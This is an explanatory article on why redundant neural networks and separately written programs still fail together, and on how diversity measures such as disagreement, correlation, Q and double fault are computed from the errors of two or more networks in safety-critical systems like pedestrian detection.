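# Measuring diversity between redundant neural networks in safety-critical systems, and why it remains an open problem

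## What is a diversity measure for redundant neural networks meant to tell an engineer?

A diversity measure is a number that should show how differently redundant neural networks behave or fail. Redundancy means running more than one version of a component so that the system can survive the failure of one. Engineers rely on it in aircraft flight controls, railway signalling and nuclear reactor protection. In the 1970s computer scientists extended it to software as N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs for the same task and the system combines their outputs. N-version machine learning applies the idea to trained models, usually neural networks, whose behaviour comes from examples rather than written rules.

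A car might have two neural networks that detect pedestrians, either of which can trigger the brakes. Both process the view of the road many times a second. Each network is a version, and each view of the road is an input. A version fails on an input if a pedestrian is in the car's path and the network does not report one. The car fails to brake only if both versions fail on the same input. How often that happens depends partly on the operating profile, the probability distribution of the inputs the car meets in use. A car driven mostly on rainy nights will meet difficult inputs more often than one driven mostly on dry afternoons.

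*True Redundancy*, by the driver-assistance and self-driving company Mobileye, describes one such system, a vehicle with one subsystem that uses only cameras and another that uses only radar and lidar (ranging by laser light). Each subsystem produces a complete model of the surroundings, and Mobileye has built development cars that drive on either one alone.

The car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 had two systems that could brake for pedestrians, but only one was switched on. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking deactivated whenever Uber's experimental driving system was in control. The companies considered the two incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no way to rank competing commands. Uber's system first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before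 impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Volvo later simulated its own system on 20 variations of her movement, and it avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real result might have been worse. Redundancy is meant for cases like this, where one system fails and a different one would probably have worked, but a single crash cannot show how often both would fail.

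### Why identical copies are not enough

The simplest form of redundancy is to run a copy of the same network on a second chip. If one chip breaks, the other carries on, but the copy does not protect against mistakes the network has learned. Those mistakes lie in the network's weights, the numbers set by training, which are the same in every copy. If the original misses a pedestrian in dark clothing, a copy that receives the same image will miss the pedestrian too. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) gives this as the reason for using different versions, such as networks with different architectures or networks trained on different subsets of the data.

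In safety engineering, a common mode fault is one that disables several redundant parts at once. Using different versions of a part may avoid some of these faults but doesn't guarantee it. For example, two networks with different designs can both miss a pedestrian in dark clothing, perhaps because few such pedestrians appear in either training set.

### From separate failures to joint failures

Three probabilities describe the pair of pedestrian detectors. Version 1 fails on an input drawn from the operating profile with probability p1, and version 2 does so with probability p2. The joint failure probability, p12, is the probability that both fail on the same input. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) define a neural network version as failing when its output differs from the correct label, and the redundant system as failing when all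 its versions are wrong at the same time. The failure probability of the two-detector system is therefore p12.

Two networks fail independently when the probability that both fail, p12, equals the product of their individual failure probabilities, p1 × p2. Suppose each detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000. If their failures are independent, the pair misses 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. If they always fail together, the pair misses one in 1,000 and the second network adds nothing. Testing each network separately would give the same miss rates in both cases.

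Most real pairs lie somewhere between these cases. Failure correlation expresses where, on a scale that runs from 0 under independence to 1 when two equally reliable versions always fail together. For two versions that each fail with probability p, and whose failures have correlation r, the joint failure probability is p² + r × p × (1 − p). With p at one in 1,000, this gives:

| Failure correlation | Joint failures per million inputs |
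|---|---|
| 0 (independence) | 1 |
| 0.01 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 101 |
| 0.6 | 600 |
| 1 (always together) | 1,000 |

Even a correlation of 0.01 makes the system here 11 times less reliable than independence predicts. Gottschalk and colleagues found correlations close to 0.60 even between the most diverse networks they compared, although they used small academic image sets, so the figure does not carry over directly to pedestrian detectors.

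Failures can also coincide less often than independence predicts. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) reports an example from an experiment with conventional programs for reactor protection. A fault in one program always produced a 1 when the correct value was 0, and a fault in another always produced a 0 when the correct value was 1, so the two could never be wrong together. Bishop's dependency factor, the ratio of actual joint failures to the number independence predicts, was far above one for some pairs of faults in that experiment and far below one for others.

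The engineer doesn't know the probability that version 2 fails given that version 1 has failed, and p12 equals p1 multiplied by that probability. For the two detectors, it could be one in 1,000 or a certainty. A diversity measure is useful in a safety calculation if an engineer can use it to calculate that probability, or at least an upper bound on it.

### What the independence assumption is worth

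Much of the commercial appeal of redundancy rests on multiplying failure probabilities. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) makes the argument most plainly: if two independent sensing subsystems each fail with probability p, both fail with probability p². If each subsystem has a human-level crash probability of about 2 in 100,000, squaring gives about 4 in 10 billion. Mobileye's published safety methodology likewise treats the probability of missing a critical object as the product of the two subsystems' separate probabilities. The company's article *AV safety demands true redundancy* compares the arrangement to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone, which are unlikely to crash at the same moment.

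According to Mobileye, a conventional design, which merges the sensor data early, needs hundreds of millions of hours of driving data for validation, whereas two separate channels need only tens of thousands. The reduction resembles taking a square root, since the square root of 100 million is 10,000. It is valid only if the channels fail independently. Separate sensors make that more plausible, since darkness affects a camera far more than a lidar, but the engineer still has no value for p12. The shorter test would not reveal dependence between the channels either, because tens of thousands of hours are too few to observe an event that should happen once in hundreds of millions of hours. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) accepts redundancy as a way to lower the validation target for each channel, and identifies dependencies and shared failure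 modes as the main threat to the result.

### Voting rules and what counts as failure

The formula for system failure depends on the voting rule, which combines the versions' outputs. Under the either-of-two rule, the car brakes if at least one detector reports a pedestrian. Under a both-must-agree rule, it brakes only if both do, so a miss by either detector causes a system failure. Under two-of-three, the car follows the majority of three detectors, and the system fails when at least two miss.

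A detector can also report a pedestrian on an empty road. Such false alarms can make a car brake suddenly and cause a rear-end collision, and they give designers a reason to make the system less sensitive. In the Tempe crash, Uber's system suppressed emergency braking for one second after it recognised a hazard. Uber told the NTSB that it had designed the system this way because it was concerned about false alarms.

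Suppose each detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and raises a false alarm on one empty road in 1,000. If the detectors err independently, the rules compare as follows.

| Voting rule | Missed pedestrians per million | False alarms per million |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two | 1 | 1,999 |
| Both must agree | 1,999 | 1 |
| Two of three | 3 | 3 |

If the versions always err together, every figure in the table becomes 1,000. Under the either-of-two rule, missed pedestrians would then be a thousand times more frequent, but false alarms would be halved. Differences between versions therefore reduce one kind of error and increase the other, so a diversity score that mixes the two cannot show whether a braking system has become safer. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) treats them separately, as safety-critical misses and "ghosts", and combines three sensing subsystems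 by majority vote.

The definition of failure also affects p1 and p2. Mobileye counts a perception error only if it inevitably leads to a crash, which excludes a missed pedestrian on a distant pavement, while a laboratory test that compares every output with a label counts that miss. Two networks might share many harmless errors and few dangerous ones, or the reverse, so diversity measured under one definition is weak evidence of diversity under the other.

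What the car can safely do after a disagreement also matters. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) explains that a system with two versions can detect that something is wrong and switch to a safe state, while a system with three can outvote the faulty version and keep operating. A reactor can shut down whenever its two channels disagree, but an aircraft in flight cannot stop. Bishop calculated how much risk staying in operation can add: if faults are independent, a majority-voting triple is up to three times as likely to let a fault through as a pair that shuts down on disagreement.

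### Three meanings of diversity

Engineers use "diversity" for differences at three stages, which Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) arrange as a chain in *Design Diversity*. Process diversity means that people develop the versions in different ways, which for neural networks includes using separate teams, separate training data and different random starting weights. Product diversity means that the finished versions differ, for example in their architecture, their weights or the sensors that feed them. Failure diversity means that the versions fail on different inputs.

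Only failure diversity enters the calculation of p12. The other kinds are easier to obtain and document, and engineers hope they lead to failure diversity. Littlewood and colleagues warn that the link is indirect. A precaution might remove shared faults that almost never cause a failure but leave the one that matters, making the versions more different without making the system safer. Theory and experiments from the 1980s had already shown that separate development does not justify assuming that versions fail independently.

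Delseny and colleagues list possible sources of dissimilarity between machine-learning components: the training dataset, the kind of model, the software framework, the inputs and the hardware. They match each source with the problems it should guard against. Different training sets, for example, help if one set is corrupt, and different hardware helps if a chip fails. An engineer can use the list to check that a design has no obvious gap, but it contains no probabilities, and a design that satisfies every line could still have a high p12.

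### Redundancy is not the same as an accuracy ensemble

Machine-learning developers often combine several models for a different reason, which is to produce output that is more accurate on average than a single model's. Such a group is an ensemble in the usual sense. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) distinguishes ensemble learning, which aims at better performance in general, from the use of redundant models to protect a system against the consequences of one model's occasional wrong output.

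Majority voting can improve average accuracy a great deal and still leave the failures that redundancy should remove. Suppose three networks each err on 1 input in 100, and a majority vote reduces the error rate to 1 in 500. That is a success for an ensemble, but the rate is still far too high for a function that must fail less than once in a million inputs. Every remaining error is a joint failure of at least two networks.

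The two goals can even conflict. In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) ran five different detectors on images from a driving simulator and scored their accuracy by mean average precision, a standard measure for object detectors on which 1 is perfect. The best single detector scored 0.588. All five together scored 0.563 when a report from any one sufficed and 0.410 when all had to agree, so by this measure the extra networks lowered accuracy. Yet all five were wrong together on only about 4 percent of the items in an average image (real objects and false detections), whereas the detector they started from was wrong on about 19 percent when it ran alone. The 4 percent is a best case, since it assumes a voting rule that always picks the correct version when there is one, but it still shows a potential benefit of redundancy that the accuracy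 score does not measure.

### The open problem

In 2001, Littlewood and colleagues described an open problem in assessing redundant systems built from conventional software. Engineers knew how to compute a system's failure probability from those of its parts and their combinations, but not how to assign a probability to two parts failing together when nobody can assume their failures are independent. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no practical method short of extensive tests of the whole system. They also distinguished achieving reliability, where a designer chooses which differences to build in, from assessing it, where someone must state how reliable the finished system is. A measure that only ranks pairs of networks correctly would help the designer, but the assessor needs a value or upper limit for p12 that holds in operation.

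Ashmore and colleagues listed as an open challenge the level of independence that developers can introduce into machine-learning models trained on the same data, and doubted how much was possible if the training data came from a common source. Delseny and colleagues, a working group with members from Airbus, Thales, Renault and the French railways among others, reached a similar position in 2021. They wrote that providing dissimilar solutions, and estimating how far these prevent common mode faults, "is clearly a challenge", and they listed how to assess dissimilarity as an unsolved problem. They also described a difficulty that affects conventional software less. Developers generally choose machine learning for tasks that no other technique performs as well, so they often cannot pair a network with an equally good program of a different kind.

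*On Neural Networks Redundancy and Diversity for Their Use in Safety-Critical Systems* (Brando, Serra and colleagues, 2023) presents diverse redundant networks as a way to reconcile deep learning with functional safety requirements. Nagao and Machida show that their diversity measures can help a designer select detectors and a voting rule. Their results for different detectors come from 2,000 images of one simulated town, for which the simulator supplied the correct labels. An assessor would still need a reason to believe that the detectors' errors overlap no more often on real roads than in the simulation.

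## Why do versions built separately still fail together?

Separately built versions fail together largely because some inputs are hard for almost every developer to handle correctly. Computer scientists worked this out for conventional software in the 1980s, through an experiment and two mathematical models.

In 1985 Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the founders of N-version programming, described the method as resting on the conjecture that if programmers work independently, two or more versions will rarely produce similar errors at the same point. "Rarely" is too vague to test, but the idea can be stated precisely as statistical independence between the versions' failures, which some practitioners already assumed in their calculations.

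### The Knight–Leveson experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested statistically whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. The task, which came from an aerospace company, was to check up to 100 simulated radar points against 15 geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program first had to pass a different set of 200 random test cases, so that this filter would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on one million random inputs. They recorded a failure whenever a program crashed or any of its 241 results differed from a trusted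 reference program's.

The individual programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on slightly less than 1 percent of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have been expected to fail together on about 126 of the million inputs. The actual number was 1,255, about 100 standard deviations higher. Three or more would have been expected to fail together on less than one input, but they did so on 704, including two on which eight programs failed.

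Distance between the programmers did not prevent shared failures, and pairs of programs developed in the same way ranged from heavy overlap to none. One Irvine program failed on fewer than one input in 1,000 overall, yet it failed on all 323 inputs on which one Virginia program failed. Another Irvine program failed 260 times, but never on an input that caused any of the nine Virginia programs to fail.

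Some joint failures came from a shared misconception. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and all 37 occurred on inputs where the first program also failed. But a shared fault does not always lead to shared failures. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers when numerical precision is limited. That fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, yet it made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* also reports that many joint failures came from faults that looked unrelated and sometimes sat in different parts of the programs. Counting similar faults is therefore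 a poor way to predict joint failures.

Knight and Leveson were replying to Avizienis and several of his former students, who had argued that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. They pointed out that their programs were more reliable than those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. They also cited a project led by NASA, in which four universities produced 20 programs and the researchers again rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson claimed a result for only one problem. Their programs were at most about 1,000 lines long, and few of the programmers had much professional experience.

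Redundancy still improved reliability on average, despite the joint failures. The experiment recorded every program's result on every input, so researchers can calculate how each group of three would have performed under two-of-three voting. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, describe the average triple as an order of magnitude more reliable than the average single program. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (2000), by the same three researchers, puts the gain at 19 times, with about 37 failures per million inputs against 698. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the average triple would have failed only about once per million inputs. Some triples were also considerably less reliable than some single programs, so a good average gives an engineer little assurance about any particular triple.

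### The Eckhardt–Lee model

Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of the problem were inherently harder than others. When they asked the programmers which parts they had found hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. David Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published a mathematical model of this idea in 1985, which Littlewood and colleagues explain in their survey.

The model treats writing a program as a random draw from all the programs a given development process could produce. Nobody could list those programs or their probabilities, but the idea makes it possible to define an input's difficulty. The difficulty function, θ(x), is the probability that a program drawn this way fails on input x. If 100 teams each wrote a program and 30 of the programs failed on x, the estimate of θ(x) would be 0.3.

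Suppose two teams work in complete isolation, so that their programs are separate draws. For any one fixed input x,

P(both fail on x) = θ(x) × θ(x) = θ(x)²

This means that the two programs fail independently on any given input. If an engineer already knows the input and its difficulty, seeing the first program fail doesn't help them predict whether the second will.

In use, though, the input is itself random and comes from the operating profile. The probability that a single program fails is then the mean of θ(x) over the profile, and the probability that both fail is the mean of θ(x)². The variance of any quantity is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean, so

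P(both fail) = (mean difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The first term on the right is the joint failure probability under independence. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Two programs can therefore fail independently on each input and still fail together more often overall than independence predicts. If the first program fails on an unknown input, that input was probably a hard one, so the second program is more likely to fail on it too. Dividing the formula by the mean difficulty shows that once one program has failed, the probability that the other fails exceeds the mean difficulty by the variance divided by the mean.

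Littlewood and colleagues illustrate the model with five possible inputs and four possible programs. A team writes program 1 with probability 0.1, program 2 with probability 0.2, program 3 with probability 0.4 and program 4 with probability 0.3. The difficulty of an input is the sum of the probabilities of the programs that fail on it.

| Input | Probability in use | Programs that fail | Difficulty |
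|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.99 | none | 0 |
| x2 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.1 |
| x3 | 0.004 | 2 and 3 | 0.6 |
| x4 | 0.0045 | 1, 2 and 3 | 0.7 |
| x5 | 0.0005 | 4 | 0.3 |

The probability that a single program fails is the mean difficulty, 0.001 × 0.1 + 0.004 × 0.6 + 0.0045 × 0.7 + 0.0005 × 0.3, or 0.0058. Squaring each difficulty before averaging gives the probability that both programs fail, 0.0037. If the programs failed independently, that probability would be 0.0058², or 0.0000336, about 110 times lower. Nearly all of the joint failure probability comes from the variance in difficulty. Once one program has failed, the other fails with probability 0.0037/0.0058, or 64 percent.

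Each further version helps less than the one before, because x3 and x4 remain hard for every new program. The probability that three separately drawn programs all fail is the mean of θ(x)³, which is 0.0024 here. If the programs failed independently, it would be about two in ten million.

The 0.0037 is an average over all the pairs of programs two teams might produce, and individual pairs can differ from it. Programs 1 and 4 never fail together. Programs 2 and 3 fail together with probability 0.0085, which is also the failure probability of each alone, so adding the second gives no extra protection.

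Real teams are rarely as isolated as the model assumes. They may use the same textbooks, and a correction to the specification goes to all of them. *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?* (Salako and Strigini, 2013) extends the model to such cases. A correction may make each program more reliable but also spread one view of the problem, so that if one program fails, the other is more likely to fail too. Complete isolation is therefore not always best. Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 aircraft partly because isolation would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch errors in the requirements.

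### Two different development methods

A project can also make its teams work differently, for example by requiring different programming languages, algorithms or test methods. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to this case in 1989. Programs built by method A have one difficulty function, θA(x), and programs built by method B have another, θB(x). On a fixed input, both programs fail with probability θA(x) × θB(x). Over the whole operating profile,

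P(both fail) = (mean of θA) × (mean of θB) + covariance of θA and θB

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard under one method tend to be hard under the other, and negative if they tend to be easy. When the two methods are the same, the covariance is the variance of difficulty, and the formula becomes Eckhardt and Lee's.

Suppose the inputs fall into two equally common types. Method A produces programs that fail with probability 0.015 on any input of type 1 and 0.005 on any input of type 2, and method B produces the reverse. Every program then fails on 1 percent of inputs on average, but the chance that two programs fail together depends on which methods produced them.

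| Pair | Joint failures per million inputs |
|---|---|
| Two programs by method A | 125 |
| Independent failures | 100 |
| One program by each method | 75 |

In principle, versions can therefore fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation between difficulty functions in the Knight–Leveson data but a negative one in data from another experiment, which Littlewood and colleagues call rather contrived.

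Under the either-of-two rule, even when the covariance is positive, a mixed pair fails together no more often than the average of an all-A pair and an all-B pair, because the square of θA(x) − θB(x) is never negative. The mixed pair can still fail together more often than the all-A pair if method B produces much less reliable programs. This guarantee does not extend to two-of-three voting. Littlewood and colleagues note that three equally reliable methods can have difficulty functions that make a mixed triple worse than three programs built by one method.

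For conventional software, the difficulty functions remained theoretical because estimating θ(x) for even one input requires many programs written separately by the same method. Littlewood and Miller found their negative correlation using 13 programs written by one method and 29 by another, but Littlewood and colleagues did not expect such data ever to exist outside an experiment. An engineer with one program by each method had no way to show whether the covariance was negative.

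Channels that use different sensors can still fail together. In *Design Diversity*, Littlewood and colleagues consider a reactor protection system in which one channel measures temperature and the other pressure. Some emergencies may be hard for the builders of both channels to handle correctly. Unless all inputs are equally difficult, which is unlikely, nobody can assume that the channels fail independently just because they share no software or sensors. The same objection applies when carmakers multiply the failure probabilities of separate camera and radar-lidar channels to get the probability that both fail.

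### Repeating the experiment with coding agents

AI coding agents, which write and test whole programs from a description, have made extra versions easy to produce. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) used them to repeat the Knight–Leveson experiment with the original specification. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages (Pascal, Python and Rust) into 69 configurations and gave each one attempt at the task. Of these, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests.

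On one million random inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs; if failures were independent, the expected number would be 115.36. The difference is 29 standard deviations, which is smaller than in 1986 but still far beyond chance. Using different languages did little to prevent joint failures. Within each language, programs failed together on 419 inputs, when the expected number was 24 for Python and fewer than 5 for each of the others. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs had failures, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

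The main cause was a mistake in geometry. Two of the 15 conditions depend on the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which is too large when the points form an obtuse triangle. The specification was also ambiguous about how to compare angles at limited precision, but this affected fewer programs.

Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible triples and applied majority voting. The mean number of failures fell from 387.44 for single programs to 130.99 for triples, and 11,844 triples never failed. They regard this as strong evidence that the technique is useful in practice.

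However, voting corrected isolated mistakes very well but had little effect on a shared one. The reported figures fit a pattern in which 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs. Any triple with at least two of those 18 then fails on all 419, whatever the third program does. This applies to 5,406 of the 17,296 possible triples. If the other triples almost never fail, the mean number of failures per triple is 5,406 × 419 / 17,296, or 131, as reported. In this pattern, 38 percent of single programs make the shared error, and 31 percent of triples still make it after voting. The correlations between programs indicate that the worst program, which failed on 10,469 inputs, shared these 419 failures but was alone in nearly all its others, so voting corrected those.

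All 48 programs were for a single small programming task, and each configuration produced only one. The models' training data overlapped, and some models had a common ancestor, so the programs were probably less separate than one would expect from the number of agents and languages.

### Hatton's argument and the reply

The software engineer Les Hatton argued in 1997 that building several versions can be better than spending the same money on one very good program, even if the versions do not fail independently. As Littlewood and colleagues summarise his argument, the gain in reliability from voting in the Knight–Leveson data was arguably larger than the gain that the best development processes usually deliver over ordinary ones. Hatton also expected the advantage of voting to grow as programs improve. If failures were independent, reducing each program's failure probability by a factor of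 10 would reduce that of a voting triple by a factor of about 100. Some experimental results suggested a weaker form of this trend for dependent failures.

Littlewood and colleagues tested the expected trend on two sets of data. With the Knight–Leveson programs, they imitated a better development process by removing the worst programs one at a time. The advantage of the average triple over the average single program first fell from 19 times to 7, then rose unevenly to 92 times after 15 programs had been removed, which broadly supports Hatton. The trend went the other way in the NASA-led experiment, which had run its 20 programs under six conditions, some with simulated sensor failures. Voting cut failures by a factor of 64 in one condition where a single program failed about 6 times per 1,000 inputs, but by a factor of only 2 in the condition where the programs were most reliable, with about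 4 failures per 100,000 inputs.

Neither experiment was designed to answer this question, as the reply acknowledges, but the model gives a reason to expect both results. A better process that mostly removes isolated mistakes improves single programs more than groups, so the advantage of voting shrinks. A better process that removes shared mistakes has the opposite effect.

In the coding-agent results, much of the benefit of voting may depend on one program. With all 48 programs in the pool, voting reduces the mean number of failures about threefold. Without the worst program, the mean for single programs falls to about 173. If that program is one of the 18 that share the 419 failures, the mean for triples falls only to about 123, and voting then reduces failures by a factor of about 1.4.

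Hatton's case is a good reason to consider several versions, and Littlewood and colleagues also think that engineers often dismiss diversity too quickly. They dispute only the general rule that several versions beat one good version, and by a growing margin as programs improve. Knowing whether this rule holds for a given project requires measuring how dependent the versions' failures are.

### From programs to neural networks

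Eckhardt, Lee, Littlewood and Miller wrote about human programmers, so applying their models to neural networks is an inference, not an established result, but the fit is close. A training recipe (the training data, architecture and training procedure) usually leaves some details to chance, such as the starting weights and the order of the training examples. A number called the random seed fixes these details. Each run with a new seed is therefore a draw from a distribution of versions, much as each new program is in the Eckhardt–Lee model.

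The important difference is cost. An engineer who wants 20 networks from one recipe needs computing time rather than 20 teams of programmers, although even computing time is expensive for the largest networks. The engineer can then estimate the difficulty of a test input from the share of networks that fail on it. If 6 of 20 pedestrian detectors miss the pedestrian in an image, its estimated difficulty is 6/20, or 0.3. The engineer can estimate how often two new networks would both miss the pedestrian by counting pairs. Both networks miss in 15 of the 190 possible pairs, or 7.9 percent. Squaring 0.3 gives 9 percent, and this method gives slightly too high a result on average because the estimate of difficulty contains sampling error.

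The engineer can do the same for a second recipe and calculate the covariance of the two difficulty functions across the test images. Littlewood and Miller needed data from dozens of programs to obtain it. The engineer could calculate it for several candidate recipes and choose the combination whose difficult images overlap least.

These estimates apply only to the test inputs, however, and the joint failure probability also depends on how common difficult inputs are in use. Suppose 1 percent of the pedestrian images a car records are hard, and each detector independently misses a tenth of those and none of the others. Each detector then misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000. Multiplying the two miss rates gives 1 joint miss per million, but both detectors actually miss 100 per million. If hard images are three times as common on another route, both miss 300 per million with the same networks.

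Inputs missing from the test set are a greater danger. Suppose one image in 10,000 shows a kind of scene that every network from the recipe gets wrong, perhaps because the training data contain no example of it. These scenes add 100 joint failures per million images. A random test set of 5,000 images would contain none of them about 60 percent of the time, and the estimated variance of difficulty would then be too low. Training more networks from the same recipe would not reveal the problem, since they would all learn from the same incomplete data.

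The formula gives an average over pairs, but the car will carry two specific networks, and the 190 pairs from one recipe may differ widely, as the pairs of programs did in the five-input example. Littlewood and colleagues give a version of the formula for two finished programs. It replaces each difficulty function with a record that contains a 1 for every input on which the program fails and a 0 for every other input. The joint failure probability is then the product of the two failure probabilities plus the covariance of the two records. For software, they considered a complete record unattainable, because it would have to cover every possible input. For two neural networks, an engineer can compile the part of each record that covers a labelled test set by running both networks on the same images.

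## How is diversity computed from the errors of two or more networks?

Most diversity measures start from a record of which test inputs each network gets wrong. An engineer runs two networks on the same labelled images and sorts the images into four groups, according to whether both networks, only the first, only the second, or neither got the image wrong.

| | Network 2 right | Network 2 wrong |
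|---|---|---|
| Network 1 right | a | b |
| Network 1 wrong | c | d |

The four counts add up to n, the number of images. If the images are a random sample from the operating profile, d/n estimates the joint failure probability, p12.

### Five measures for a pair of networks

*Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles* (Kuncheva and Whitaker, 2003) collected the measures then in use because the field had no accepted definition of diversity. Five of them can be computed from the four counts alone.

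| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | (b + c)/n | Share of images on which exactly one network is wrong |
| Double fault | d/n | Share of images on which both are wrong |
| Correlation, ρ | (ad − bc)/√((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)) | Failure correlation, estimated from test images |
| Q statistic | (ad − bc)/(ad + bc) | Tendency to err on the same images, from −1 to 1 |
| Kappa, κ | (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement) | Agreement beyond what chance would produce |

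A high disagreement counts as diverse. For the other four measures, a low value does.

In the formula for kappa, observed agreement is (a + d)/n, the share of images on which the networks are both right or both wrong. Chance agreement is the share on which they would agree if they failed independently at the same error rates. Two networks that are each right on 99 percent of images would agree on 98.02 percent by chance, so an observed agreement of 99 percent is less than one percentage point above chance.

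Correlation and Q both have ad − bc in the numerator, and kappa can be rewritten the same way. If the networks failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would be the product of their two error counts, divided by n. Subtracting that number from d and multiplying by n gives ad − bc. All three measures are therefore zero when joint failures are exactly as common as independence predicts, and positive when they are more common. The measures differ only in their denominators. Correlation and kappa are equal when the two networks have the same error rate.

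Q takes the most extreme values of the three. Kuncheva and Whitaker note that Q always has the same sign as the correlation and is at least as far from zero. It is 1 when one network makes all of its errors on inputs that the other also gets wrong, and −1 when the networks share no errors. Suppose two networks each err on 100 of 10,000 images and never on the same one. Q is −1, but the correlation is only −0.01, because the correlation between two rare events cannot fall far below zero. An engineer who looks only at the correlation could mistake these networks for independent ones.

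Researchers still use these measures for deep networks. *Promoting High Diversity Ensemble Learning with EnsembleBench* (2020), for example, calculates kappa, Q and disagreement for each pair of models and averages each measure over the group.

### Why the more diverse pair can fail more often

Two pairs of networks, each tested on 10,000 images, show how the measures can mislead. In pair A, each network errs on 100 images, and both err on the same 50. In pair B, each network errs on 400 images, and both err on the same 80.

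| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Correlation and kappa | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Q statistic | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Double fault | 0.5% | 0.8% |

Pair B looks more diverse than pair A by every measure except double fault, but its networks fail together more often. Pair A is therefore safer under the either-of-two rule.

Pair B has higher disagreement because its networks make more errors, which gives them more chances to disagree. Two networks that each err on 1 percent of images can disagree on at most 2 percent, even if they never err on the same image. Pair B also has a lower correlation, because correlation compares joint failures with the number expected if the networks failed independently. Pair B's 80 joint failures are 5 times the expected 16, while pair A's 50 are 50 times the expected 1.

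An engineer can still use the correlation to calculate the joint failure probability, but only together with the error rates. For networks with different error rates, the formula for equally reliable versions becomes

p12 = p1 × p2 + ρ × √(p1(1 − p1) × p2(1 − p2))

For pair A this gives 0.0001 + 0.0049, or 0.5 percent, and for pair B 0.0016 + 0.0064, or 0.8 percent.

Pair B gains more from redundancy because its second network cuts the failure rate by a factor of five, from 4 percent to 0.8 percent, while pair A's second network only halves pair A's failure rate. A high diversity score can indicate that redundancy helps a lot, but not that the system is reliable. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) makes the same distinction for programs written by language models, noting that strong versions with highly correlated failures can be very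 reliable as a group and still gain little from voting.

In *N-version Machine Learning Models for Safety Critical Systems* (2019), Fumio Machida of the University of Tsukuba proposed a measure more directly linked to system failure. It divides the number of shared errors by the number of errors the more reliable network makes, which gives 0.5 for pair A and 0.2 for pair B. This estimates the probability that the other network fails when the more reliable one has failed, which an engineer needs to get from p1 to p12. But pair B again has the better score, and the pairs are ranked correctly only after each score is multiplied by the more reliable network's error rate.

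Another weakness of disagreement, correlation and Q is that they treat right and wrong answers symmetrically. Suppose each network in a pair is right on only 100 of 10,000 images, and both are right on 50. This pair has the same disagreement, correlation and Q as pair A, although its networks fail together on 98.5 percent of images. Kuncheva and Whitaker list double fault among the measures without this symmetry.

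### Scores for three or more networks

The simplest way to score a group of three or more networks is to average a pairwise measure over all pairs, but the average doesn't always show whether a majority vote works. Kuncheva and Whitaker give an example in which two networks are always right and a third is always wrong, so a majority vote is always right. If a copy of the bad network replaces one of the good ones, the vote is always wrong. The average disagreement is the same in both cases. An entropy measure, which describes how evenly the group splits between right and wrong, also gives both groups its highest possible score.

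Another of Kuncheva and Whitaker's measures is the variance, across images, of the share of networks that are right. It corresponds to the variance of difficulty in the Eckhardt–Lee model. They illustrate it with seven networks, each right 60 percent of the time. The variance is 0.240 if the networks are identical, 0.034 if they are independent and 0.004 if they mostly err on different images. The value for independent networks is above zero only because seven networks give an imprecise estimate of each image's difficulty.

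*Combining diverse neural nets* (Sharkey and Sharkey, 1997) sorts groups of networks into four levels of diversity according to how they fail on a given test set.

| Level | Shared failures on the test set | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No input defeats more than one network | Always right |
| 2 | Some inputs defeat several networks, but never a majority | Always right |
| 3 | Some inputs defeat the majority, but none defeats every network | Sometimes wrong |
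| 4 | Some inputs defeat every network | Sometimes wrong |

The levels help a designer choose how to combine the outputs. A simple majority vote is enough at levels 1 and 2. At level 3, a more complex rule, such as weighting some networks more heavily, might recover the right answer. At level 4, no rule that selects one of the networks' answers can always be right.

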